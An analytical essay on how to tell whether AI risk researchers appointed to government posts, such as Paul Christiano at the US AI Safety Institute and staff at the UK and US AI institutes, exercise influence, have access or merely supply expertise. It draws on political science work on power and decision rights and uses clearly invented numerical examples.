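# Telling influence, access and expertise supply apart in government appointments

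## Government posts held by AI risk researchers, and the dispute over what they show

In April 2024 the US Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, appointed Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body for testing advanced AI systems. Christiano was already known in the small field that studies how advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm and how to prevent it. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that looks for ways to keep future AI in line with human interests, and had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists his duties as designing and running tests of the most capable models, chiefly for abilities that concern national security, and contributing guidance on testing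 and on making the models safer.

Some observers take an appointment like this as proof that people worried about AI catastrophe now have political influence, meaning that policy ends up closer to what Christiano wants than it would with someone else in the job. He may instead have only access, meaning that the people in charge hear him regularly but decide as they would have anyway. Or he may be supplying expertise to a department that had already decided what to test and needed one of the few people who knew how.

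The announcement of Christiano's appointment is compatible with influence, access and expertise supply. Raimondo's stated reason was that "we need the top talent our nation has to offer", which sounds like a hire for skill. But whoever designs a test also partly decides which dangers it can find, so the role could carry influence too. The announcement contains nothing about Christiano's budget or who could overrule him. Neither can be inferred from his job title, because governments hire people on very different terms.

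### Kinds of post

A political appointee in the United States is someone whom the president, or an official acting for the president, chooses for a post that normally changes hands with the administration. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Ready to Serve* counts about 4,000 such posts, about 1,200 of which need Senate confirmation. The federal government pays the salaries, and the president can generally dismiss the senior appointees. Agency heads usually fill the more junior political posts, which belong to a class called Schedule C. According to the Office of Personnel Management's *Position Descriptions*, the agency head can remove a Schedule C appointee at any time, and the post ceases to exist when its holder leaves.

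Career officials normally stay when the government changes. In Britain, departments employ them on merit, after an open competition, to serve the administration of the day, according to the UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026). The department pays them and can dismiss them. American agencies work in much the same way, and some officials who face dismissal can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Categories of Federal Civil Service Employment*.

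The Trump administration narrowed that protection in 2026. In February, OPM issued a rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a class for career posts that shape policy. About 50,000 people are affected, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). When an agency moves a post into the class, the holder loses the usual dismissal procedures and right of appeal. PolicyRisk's *New Rules Aim to Ease Firing of Policy Employees* reports that President Trump signed an order on 3 June that places posts in the class. Officials in those posts entered by the career route but are now much easier to remove.

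British ministers personally choose their special advisers, subject to the Prime Minister's approval, and the state pays them as temporary civil servants. Unlike other civil servants, they may give political advice, as the Institute for Government's *Special adviser appointments and the constitution* sets out. Either the minister or the Prime Minister can end the appointment. The Cabinet Office's *Model Contract for Special Advisers* (2026) normally allows three months' notice, but the job ends without notice if the minister leaves the post or a general election takes place. Ministers also personally choose "policy advisers", who follow ordinary civil service rules. The Institute for Government's *How can ministers bring external support into departments?* calls that role ill-defined.

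For AI testing, the fixed-term technical hire matters more. British law lets a department skip open competition when it needs a skill that the civil service lacks. The department employs and pays the specialist, usually for no more than two years, and can dismiss them or let the term run out. Kate Owen, chief executive of the Civil Service Commission, writes in *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* that the Commission, which regulates recruitment, must approve any such hire at director level or above and any term longer than two years. The specialists are full civil servants and follow the same code of conduct as the rest.

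In 2024, the British AI institute asked the Civil Service Commission for help recruiting people who were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission let it hire a small number without open competition, subject to technical and behavioural interviews, and later raised the number. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with drawing top technical people into government on salaries below the private sector's.

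A secondee works in government on loan from another employer, such as a university or a company. The two employers agree on the loan and on who pays the salary, and either can usually end it. British departments can take secondees without open competition for up to two years. Rob Reich, whom Raimondo made a senior adviser in the same announcement as Christiano, came from Stanford University on public service leave, a similar arrangement.

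Unlike secondees, outside-funded fellows are paid by a foundation or non-profit, which often selects them before a government office agrees to take them. The office can end the placement, and the funder can stop the money. The American institute used several of these routes at once in a December call for AI experts, which offered federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*.

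Members of advisory bodies mostly keep their day jobs. In Britain, a minister usually appoints them, often after an open competition. A minister who wants a particular person for a short task can instead make a direct ministerial appointment, usually for less than 18 months, with a possible extension of up to 18 more. Under the 2026 guidance, these appointees are expected to work unpaid, though a department may pay them. The minister or a successor can end the appointment at any time. Some direct appointees lead teams, as Kate Bingham did when she chaired the Covid vaccine taskforce. In the United States, the president chooses and can remove the members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, who serve without pay.

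Job titles do not reliably show which of these posts someone holds. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. She then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to a separate AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) lists all four titles but does not give the legal route for any of them. Someone counting appointments could record her once or four times.

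### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce. (Foundation models are large, general-purpose AI systems.) On 18 June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the taskforce's chair, reporting to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The government assigned the taskforce safety research before the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted that November (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). The taskforce became the institute the same month.

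On 14 February 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), writing to the chair of the Commons science committee, argued that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

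The abbreviation UK AISI stands for both names. The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and describes its mission as equipping governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The AI Taskforce that Leung joined in 2026 is a different body from Hogarth's. Ollie Ilott, a senior civil servant, leads the newer taskforce from the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August.

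The American institute also dates from November 2023, when the Biden administration announced it. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. Its original purpose was to develop the science of measuring whether AI is safe and trustworthy. In June 2025, according to NIST, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped the word "safety", but FedScoop judged that the main role stayed more or less the same.

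By early November 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name matches Trump's campaign to have Americans say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*

The formal mission of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST, is to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates models for dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign rivals' systems and is tasked with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, a task with no counterpart in UK AISI's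 stated mission.

CAISSI remains part of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Anyone who joined in 2024 and stayed has worked under three names and a changed mission, so a list of "AI safety appointments" depends partly on the year it is compiled.

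### Why people count appointments

People who worry about AI catastrophe see an appointment as a sign that their concern has reached government. When Hogarth became chair in 2023, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, shared his call for recruits in a post titled *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*. The member mentioned Hogarth's article on slowing the race towards "God-like" AI and added that he "seems to take X-risks from AI seriously" (X-risks, or existential risks, are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). The government had introduced him by citing his start-up, his venture capital fund and his commercial connections. Both descriptions are fair, but the forum member's suggests influence, while the government's suggests that he was hired for his expertise.

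Effective altruism is a movement whose followers use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money or time. They have concentrated on global health, animal welfare and preventing catastrophes. The movement's donors were among the largest early funders of research on AI risk, so many people in that field have received its money or worked in its organisations, whether or not they call themselves effective altruists.

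Critics see the same appointments as capture, meaning that a public body comes to serve a particular group instead of everyone. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that such fellows would draw lawmakers towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI already does, or towards rules that suit the largest AI companies. An outside salary is good evidence that a funder helped someone get into government, but not of what that person changed there.

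Two events then made it harder to conduct the count calmly. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been effective altruism's best-known donor, and a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023. The same month, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days. Two of the directors who voted him out had links to effective altruism, and many commentators blamed the movement, although the board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been consistently candid with it.

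After that, appointees had good reason to avoid the label, and their opponents to apply it widely. In March 2024, before Raimondo's announcement, VentureBeat cited anonymous sources who said NIST staff objected to Christiano because of his association with effective altruism. Two people counting "effective altruists in government" can now reach different totals from the same list of names, depending on whether they go by what the appointees call themselves, who funded them or where they worked.

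Researchers who study influence have a more practical reason to count posts. A conversation between an adviser and a minister usually leaves no public record, whereas a post comes with a name, a date and often a list of duties. But the public records of posts are incomplete. The British government promised in July 2023 to publish annual lists of direct ministerial appointments, and the Institute for Government later found that none had appeared. Under the 2026 guidance, departments are to announce each appointment with its terms of reference, but sensitive roles, including those in national security, can be exempted. The Civil Service Commission publishes a list of the hires made without open competition that it has approved at director level and above. The list omits specialists below that level, so a count from these records will include the senior advisers but miss many of the people who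 run the tests.

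## Influence, access and expertise supply defined

Even a complete list of posts would not show what the people in them changed. To judge that, an observer has to know what counts as influence and what does not.

### Influence

An appointee has influence if policy ends up closer to what they want than it would have under whoever would probably have held the post instead.

The causal part goes back to the political scientist Dahl, who wrote in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep to the right. He has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who turns traffic off its usual route does have power. Dahl measured the amount of power as M = p1 − p2, where p1 is the chance that B acts if A does something and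 p2 is the chance if A does nothing. In one of his examples, the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the President appeals for it on television and a 0.1 chance if not, so M is 0.3.

This measure does not take into account what A wants. A father whose son reliably goes swimming when asked to mow the lawn has what Dahl called negative power. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) quotes Jack Nagel's 1975 definition, which does include preferences and treats influence as a causal relation between what an actor prefers and what happens. An adviser who irritates a minister into doing the opposite of what the adviser wants has had an effect, but has not advanced the adviser's cause.

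Dahl compares A acting with A doing nothing, which is a good way to measure the power of a post but overstates what one appointment contributes. If the policeman stays at home, his sergeant sends a colleague with the same traffic plan, and the drivers turn the same way. An observer who wants to know what a movement gained when one of its members took a post should compare that member with whoever would have been appointed instead.

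### Access and expertise supply

An appointee has access if the people who decide hear them regularly, whether or not the decision changes. Those people may differ from the ones with formal authority to sign. A minister, or the private secretary who keeps the minister's diary, grants access by deciding whether to let the appointee in, how often and on what subjects. Access therefore comes in degrees, from an annual round table to a weekly meeting. It is also narrower than being involved or well known, because a committee seat or a famous name does not establish that a minister listens. *Conceptualising the policy engagement of interest groups* (Halpin and Fraussen, 2017) treats involvement, access and prominence as separate things.

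Ministers sometimes grant access to quieten a critic, but more often they do so because they need information. Bouwen (2002), in *A Comparative Study of Business Lobbying in the European Parliament*, tests a theory of access as an exchange on the European Union's main institutions. In this theory, the institutions lack the staff to gather all the information they need, so they give access to businesses that can supply it, including expert knowledge, but are not obliged to change their positions in return.

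An appointee supplies expertise if they provide scarce skill towards a goal set by someone else, usually the principal (the minister, president or official who appoints them and can overrule or remove them). An engineer who builds tests of whether an AI model can help make a pathogen is supplying expertise if the minister had already decided to test for that. The contribution can be very large. Suppose the engineer's tests catch seven out of ten dangerous abilities, and the likely replacement's would have caught four. The engineer has then made the government much better at what it already meant to do, without changing its policy.

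Asking whether a matter is technical is a poor way to separate expertise from influence. Dür describes a case study by Irina Michalowitz of an oil shipping forum that opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution. The fund did not come about, yet Michalowitz concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because it influenced only technical questions. Dür replies that a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential. The same seems right for an appointee, however technical the work, provided that they caused the result.

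### A formula for influence

Researchers have tried to put numbers on influence by placing policies along a scale. Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz, whose work Dür reviews, studied 15 European Commission proposals in four countries. They took the distance between an interest group's ideal policy and the lead ministry's initial position, and subtracted the distance between the group's ideal and the country's final position. For an appointee, the policy under the likely replacement can take the place of the ministry's initial position:

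Influence = |P − R| − |P − A|

P is the policy the appointee prefers, R is the policy under the likely replacement, and A is the policy under the appointee. The bars mean distance, so the sign of each difference does not matter.

All the numbers in the table below are invented. The scale runs from 0, where the government never tests AI models, to 100, where no company may release a model until the government has tested and approved it. The appointee prefers 80, and policy before the appointment is at 40.

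| Invented case | Under the replacement (R) | Under the appointee (A) | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The appointee persuades a doubtful minister | 40 | 55 | 40 − 25 = 15 |
| The minister already agreed with the appointee | 75 | 75 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| The appointee annoys the minister | 40 | 30 | 40 − 50 = −10 |
| The appointee limits a retreat from testing | 10 | 30 | 70 − 50 = 20 |

The appointee who limits a retreat has the most influence, even though policy moved from 40 to 30, away from what that appointee wanted. Dür likewise points out that a lobbying group that seems to have lost may have prevented something worse.

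These results depend heavily on R, which nobody observes. Similarly, *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) reports that assessments of lobbying success depend on whether researchers consider a reversion point, the policy that would apply if no new decision were made. With appointments, researchers also have to guess who the replacement would have been. In the example of the appointee who persuades a doubtful minister, suppose the runner-up was equally likely to have left policy at 40 or brought it to 60. The average distance under the replacement is then 30 instead of 40, and the appointee's influence falls from 15 to 5. If the runner-up would certainly have reached 60, it is −5. Anyone who claims that an appointee had influence should be able to say whom they are comparing the appointee with.

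A single scale also doesn't show how much each issue matters to the appointee. Dür gives the example of a group that succeeds on only 20% of issues, including all those it cares about most. An appointee may likewise lose most arguments but win the one they took the job for.

### The selection problem

Policy ends up 5 points from the appointee's ideal when the minister already agrees, and 25 points away when the appointee persuades a doubtful minister. An observer who judges influence by how closely policy matches an appointee's views would therefore rank the first appointee, who had no influence, above the second, who had some.

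This is the selection problem, and it is likely to be common. A minister who wants strict testing will look for someone who has argued for it. The two then agree because the minister chose for agreement, and the policy would have been much the same under anyone else on the shortlist. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses the suggestion that people who get what they want without trying have luck rather than power. On that view, the appointee was lucky to have a minister who already wanted the same policy.

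Agreement can also develop after the appointment. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by how closely the Senate's decisions between 1946 and 1954 matched their votes. He noted a flaw in this method, which he called the problem of the chameleon. A senator who always guessed correctly how the majority would vote, and voted the same way, would top the ranking without influencing anyone. An adviser who works out what the minister wants and recommends it would look just as successful.

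The appointment may still result from influence that someone exerted earlier. Dür lists the selection of decision-makers among the channels open to interest groups, and warns that studies which measure only later changes of position will miss it. Suppose that the AI risk network, the people, organisations and funders whose shared concern is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, had spent years convincing the minister, or had trained everyone on the shortlist. The appointee's own influence would be close to zero, because any other candidate would have done the same. The network's influence could be considerable, but the evidence for it would come from the years before the appointment, and the comparison would be with a government that the network had never reached. People who cite an appointment as proof of the network's influence often fail to separate that influence from the appointee's.

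### From appointment to influence, premise by premise

People usually argue that X had influence because a minister appointed X and policy moved in the direction X favored. The full argument has four premises, and people rarely state the last one.

1. A minister appointed X to the post.
2. X wanted a particular policy.
3. After the appointment, policy moved towards it.
4. Policy would have stayed further away under the likely replacement.

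The appointment is normally recorded, but its date can be misleading. Someone who informally advised a department for months before taking a post may have done their most important work during that time.

What X wanted is harder to establish. Dür warns that interviews tend to uncover the positions people take for strategic reasons, and that people misrepresent their preferences even after the event. A position X published before the appointment is better evidence, because X had less reason then to fit in with the minister. The position also has to be specific. "Takes AI risk seriously" is compatible with licensing, voluntary tests or more money for research, so almost any AI policy could be counted as a move in X's direction.

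Judging whether policy moved after an appointment requires knowing the order of events. Dahl describes a company whose president announces new policies and gets immediate compliance. An investigator then discovers that the head of sales had suggested every one of them. Official announcements can help establish the order. When Raimondo appointed Christiano in 2024, the department already listed tests for abilities that concern national security among his duties, so the institute's later tests of that kind are not enough on their own to show that he moved it towards such testing.

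X can have influence even if policy does not move towards X, as the invented retreat from testing shows. The argument rests on the unstated premise about the replacement. By definition, X had influence if that premise is true and none if it is false, however well policy suits them. Supporting the premise requires accounting for other things that could have moved policy, such as the minister's existing views, an accident or a change in public opinion. Useful evidence would include the rest of the shortlist and whatever the department had drafted before X arrived.

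Reputation is a poor measure of influence. In European trade policy, according to Dür, non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists each complain that the other side has the influence. Comparing preferences with outcomes has a more consistent bias and is likely to overestimate influence.

### Three advisers with the same title

Imagine three countries that are alike in every relevant way. Each has a chief adviser on AI testing, and the advisers, Ames, Bell and Cole, have the same pay and job description. All three want the law to require government tests before a company releases a powerful model, but their ministers prefer to keep testing voluntary.

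Ames spends several months arguing for compulsory tests, and the minister agrees. Ames has influence, because the runner-up for the job thought voluntary tests were enough and would have left the minister's plan alone.

Bell meets the minister every Monday and makes the same case. The minister listens, asks sensible questions and keeps testing voluntary. Bell has access.

Cole rarely sees the minister and never raises the matter, but does supply expertise. The minister wanted tests of whether AI models can help with cyber-attacks, and Cole is one of the few people who can build them. Cole delivers them a year earlier than the runner-up for the post could have.

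So far, a newspaper reader could tell Ames apart from Bell and Cole, because only Ames's country has changed its policy. But suppose criminals then use an untested model in a serious cyber-attack, and the parliaments in Bell's and Cole's countries respond by making tests compulsory. All three countries now have the policy their adviser wanted, and all three advisers have the same title. A count of appointments followed by favourable policy would include all three, although only Ames influenced the policy.

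The attack might also have pushed Ames's country into compulsory tests. If so, the runner-up would have ended up with the same law, only later. Ames's influence would then be that the law came some months earlier, so a claim about influence needs a date as well as a comparison.

### When findings change what a minister wants

Suppose instead that there is no attack, but Cole's tests show that a model can break into a power company's network without human help. The minister reads the results and decides that testing should be compulsory after all. Cole took the job to serve the minister's goal and did not argue for any policy, but the test results led the minister to change that goal.

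Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, which opened a journal issue on expert networks, gives the best-known account of how this happens. He defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project. Governments turn to them when they are uncertain, often after a crisis. The experts may identify decision-makers' interests for them directly, or point out features of a problem from which decision-makers work out those interests themselves. One of his examples is possible damage to the ozone layer, where governments could not tell what was at stake without scientists.

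This looks like both expertise supply and influence. The difference depends on what the runner-up would have found. If any competent team would have followed the minister's instructions and reported the same break-in, then R equals A and Cole's influence is zero. The minister changed their mind because of the facts, which Cole happened to deliver. If the runner-up would have tested for something else, or called the same result inconclusive, then Cole had influence, even without arguing for compulsory tests.

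Haas gives reasons to expect that the choice of expert often matters. He argues that the information experts provide is a product of interpretation, not guesswork or raw data, and that an expert community's wider outlook informs its advice. Experts can also rule out options as unworkable, leaving the minister a shorter list. The choice of expert is more likely to matter in a young field, where competent people still disagree about what a test result means.

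Cole's views might change too. Suppose Cole had favoured voluntary tests until the results came in. If the formula uses Cole's old preference, Cole appears to have had negative influence, which is absurd because Cole now wants what the minister has decided. If it uses the new one, any appointee could claim success by switching to the minister's view in time. A reasonable compromise is to accept a changed preference only if the appointee recorded it, with reasons, before the minister's view was known.

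Haas observes that leaders may seek expert advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, and can later blame the experts if it fails. He adds that these experts may still impose their views and move policy towards goals the leaders never had in mind. A post can therefore begin as expertise supply and later turn into influence.

It is uncertain how often experts change what governments want. Haas asks researchers to compare countries where an epistemic community was active with countries where it was not, and to identify credible alternatives that its influence ruled out. But most work on epistemic communities has been limited to groups of scientists and single cases, as Cross (2013) points out in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*. It is also debatable whether the AI risk network is an epistemic community. Haas requires shared beliefs about causes as well as shared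 values, and the network's members share a concern but disagree about how likely catastrophe is and what would prevent it.

### Boxes or dimensions

Putting each appointment in a single category would be convenient for anyone counting them, and there are other reasons to do it. An expert who serves a goal that the minister has set is doing something different from an adviser who changes that goal, and nobody can do both to the same goal in the same decision. Single categories also commit the person counting to a classification that could be wrong, whereas one that gives every appointee a little influence, some access and some expertise never can be.

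Appointees take part in many decisions and can play a different role in each. Christiano's duties included running tests and contributing guidance on testing. Someone in that job could supply expertise by running a test the department had asked for, and influence which tests came next. Treating influence, access and expertise supply as mutually exclusive would also make evidence of skill count against influence. If Bouwen's exchange of expertise for access works inside government as it does in lobbying, this is backwards, because skill gives an appointee the access that makes persuasion possible.

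Influence, access and expertise supply are better treated as separate dimensions, each judged decision by decision. Most appointees will then have a mixed record. A judgement can still be shown to be wrong as long as zero is a possible answer. For influence, zero should be a frequent answer because ministers often choose people who agree with them.

### Influence that leaves no visible change

Some influence prevents decisions from being made. Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, argued that political scientists had been studying only one of the two ways people exercise power, which is by openly taking part in a decision. People also exercise power by upholding values and procedures that keep an issue from coming up. When this fully succeeds, there is no decision for a researcher to study.

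Bachrach and Baratz criticized Dahl's study of local politics in New Haven, Connecticut. The mayor, Richard Lee, dealt with a citizens' commission that neither made proposals of its own nor vetoed his. Dahl took this as evidence that the commission was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might equally have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would oppose.

An appointee could influence policy by preventing a change. They might talk colleagues out of a plan to abolish AI testing before the minister hears of it, or the colleagues might never draft the plan because they know the appointee would fight it. In both cases the testing policy on the public record stays the same, and an observer looking for changes would conclude that the appointee had no influence.

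The formula covers this case because it compares policy under two people instead of at two dates. Suppose policy stays at 40 under the appointee, who prefers 80, but would have fallen to 20 under the replacement. The appointee's influence is 60 − 40 = 20, even though policy did not change. The result is the same if the appointee said nothing and policy stayed at 40 only because colleagues expected resistance.

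The objection still mostly holds when it comes to finding the evidence. Dür notes that researchers who pick their cases from the European Commission's database of proposals will miss proposals that lobbying stopped before they were introduced, and so underestimate influence. A study of appointments that looks only at published policy has the same weakness. Dahl accepted that the data his definition requires may often be unavailable, but he defended the definition because it lets researchers see how their substitutes fall short.

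The opposite mistake is to assume hidden influence wherever policy does not change. On that reasoning, an appointee is powerful whether or not policy changes. Someone who claims that an appointee blocked a proposal should be able to name the proposal, say who would have put it forward, and explain why the person likely to have been appointed instead would have let it through. Helpful evidence would include an early draft in the department's files, a similar department without such an appointee where the same proposal went ahead, or colleagues reviving the proposal soon after the appointee leaves.

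## What the appointee may decide

An appointee who dislikes a colleague's plan can argue against it or, in some posts, refuse to approve it. Refusing requires a decision right, which is recognised authority to propose, approve, carry out or check a class of decisions. Governments often write decision rights down, so an observer can look them up without knowing what happened in meetings. This makes them a useful marker, which is an observable fact that makes influence, access or expertise supply more or less likely.

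### The four steps of a decision

In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), Fama and Jensen divided decisions into four steps to explain how organisations survive when the people who run them do not bear most of the financial consequences. The steps are initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring the decision-makers' performance and rewarding them accordingly).

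In a government body that tests AI, a scientist might propose testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons. The minister approves the plan, engineers run the tests, and auditors later check whether the work was worth the money. Within government, the engineers are carrying out a decision to test, though their work is easy to misclassify because it checks a company's product.

Fama and Jensen expected large organisations to let people with detailed knowledge propose and carry out decisions, while others approve and check those decisions. They studied only private organisations. If government works similarly, most technical appointees will lack the power to approve anything important, even if ministers nearly always accept their proposals.

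An appointee who may only carry out decisions is more likely to be supplying expertise, and one who may only comment needs access to have any effect. The right to propose or approve decisions makes influence more likely but doesn't prove it, because the right usually comes with the post, and the person likely to have been appointed instead would have had it too.

### Formal and real authority

Ministers sign far more decisions than they have time to study. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects suits them best. If the principal succeeds, they pick their own favourite. Otherwise they accept the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice could turn out very badly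 and the subordinate's favourite is always worth something to the principal.

If E is the chance that the principal learns enough to choose alone, and e is the chance that the subordinate does, the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E) × e. To use invented numbers, a minister might have a 0.2 chance of working out the best way to test AI models, and the appointee a 0.9 chance. The appointee's proposal then decides the matter with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If hiring a second expert raises E to 0.7, that probability falls to 0.27. In the model it would fall further, because subordinates put less work into proposals that the principal is likely to overrule.

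Principals also choose how hard to study the options. The benefit of becoming informed, before counting the effort, is (1 − αe) × B, where B is the value of the principal's favourite project and α is the share of that value the principal can expect from the subordinate's favourite. With e at 0.9, a minister who trusts the appointee (α = 0.9) gains only 0.19B from becoming informed, while one who suspects that the appointee wants something very different (α = 0.3) gains 0.73B. A minister with too many responsibilities finds it harder to study each one, and an urgent decision leaves less time to study, so both give the subordinate more real authority.

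The subordinate loses that authority when the principal learns enough to disagree, often because higher stakes have made the subject worth a minister's time. Aghion and Tirole also describe a case in which an uninformed principal does not approve proposals automatically. If one of the plausible options would do real harm, the principal accepts a proposal only after seeing evidence that rules that option out. Ministers are often in this position, and many can choose to do nothing instead.

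Real authority does not prove influence. An appointee has the most real authority when the minister trusts them, and ministers tend to trust people who agree with them. Another candidate with the same views might therefore have made the same proposals.

### A ladder for coding decision rights

Coding means sorting facts about a person or post into categories by written rules, so that researchers can count and compare cases. Researchers can code decision rights on an ordered scale. Aghion and Tirole describe three arrangements that fit on this scale: the subordinate needs approval first, the superior can reverse the decision afterwards at some cost, or the superior cannot overrule it at all. The rights to comment on a decision and to veto it add further levels.

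| Rung | Right over one class of decisions | Document that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | May comment | Terms of reference or a job description that mentions only advice |
| 2 | May propose, but a superior must approve | Job description, with an organisation chart that identifies the superior |
| 3 | May veto other people's proposals | A written procedure that requires the appointee's signature, and signed decisions |
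| 4 | May decide, but a superior can reverse the decision | Delegation letter |
| 5 | May decide without approval, and no superior can reverse the decision | Statute |

In a delegation letter, a minister or agency head gives someone else the authority to make specific decisions. The letter is better evidence of an appointee's powers than a job description, which the department usually writes before anyone takes the post. An organisation chart shows who can overrule the appointee but not what the appointee may decide. A signature proves who approved a decision, although the person signing may have read very little of the file.

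The coder should give each class of decisions its own rung and date, because an appointee may be free to choose test methods but have no say over publication. If the relevant document is missing, the coder should enter "unknown" rather than the lowest rung. Carrying out work and checking it should each have a separate yes-or-no entry, because an engineer can run every test without having chosen any of them.

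Paul Christiano's duties at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, for example, included contributing guidance on testing, which fits rung 2, and running tests, which counts as a "yes" for carrying out. They also included designing tests, which could be rung 2 or rung 4 depending on who had to approve the designs. The announcement of his appointment doesn't specify who that was.

Finally, appointees cannot have more legal power over companies than their organisation has. Coding someone at the American or British institute therefore starts with the institute's own legal powers.

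### CAISI's powers in 2026

On its page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised September 2026), NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes its AI work as research, testing, guidelines, standards and the application of good practice. Neither that role nor the voluntary agreements under which CAISI (renamed CAISSI in the autumn) tests models gives CAISI the power to block a model's release. Its staff are therefore on rung 1 for release decisions.

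President Trump gave some important decision rights to agencies other than CAISI. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, summarised the President's executive order of 2 June in a letter released later that month (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Under the order, the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A CAISI official might know more about these tests than anyone at the Treasury and still have no recognised say in setting the threshold.

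Senator Budd was writing about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its test results. He cited a Wall Street Journal story of 9 June, whose headline connected White House control of the unit with growing national security concerns. As recently as 1 May, CAISI had published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Budd argued that publishing such work helped American researchers and businesses avoid unsafe systems, and asked that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible".

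The evidence that publication stopped is stronger than the evidence about who stopped it. In an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November, the reporter states directly that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and adds that Congress began asking why in August. The evidence for the instruction to stop comes from press reports. If those reports are right, CAISI was on rung 4 at most for publication before June, because a superior could withdraw its freedom to publish without changing the law, and on rung 2 or lower afterwards.

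Accounts of who directs the centre rely even more on unnamed people. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site. A senior Commerce Department official told the site that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. The Information also cited a White House official on a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials, whom it did not name, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

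The two anonymous former officials who spoke to the Associated Press described only a request to report informally, which is weaker than a transfer. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. In November, CAISI was still formally part of the Commerce Department. The head of NIST was its acting director, after two permanent directors had left that year.

Anonymous sources in different positions agree that control was moving towards the White House, so the general direction is credible, but their accounts do not establish which decisions moved. An informal reporting line could mean a weekly briefing or a requirement to clear every test, which are different levels of control.

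### Independence or prominence

Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the new arrangement will politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons. They worry that the centre's findings could be changed or played down to suit the technology industry. The halt in publication gives these fears some support, because outsiders can no longer compare the centre's results with what officials say about them.

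The Commerce Department is part of the executive branch, and the president can dismiss its Secretary, so CAISI was never independent of the president. But it may have lost some distance from the president's staff and the protection of working inside a technical agency.

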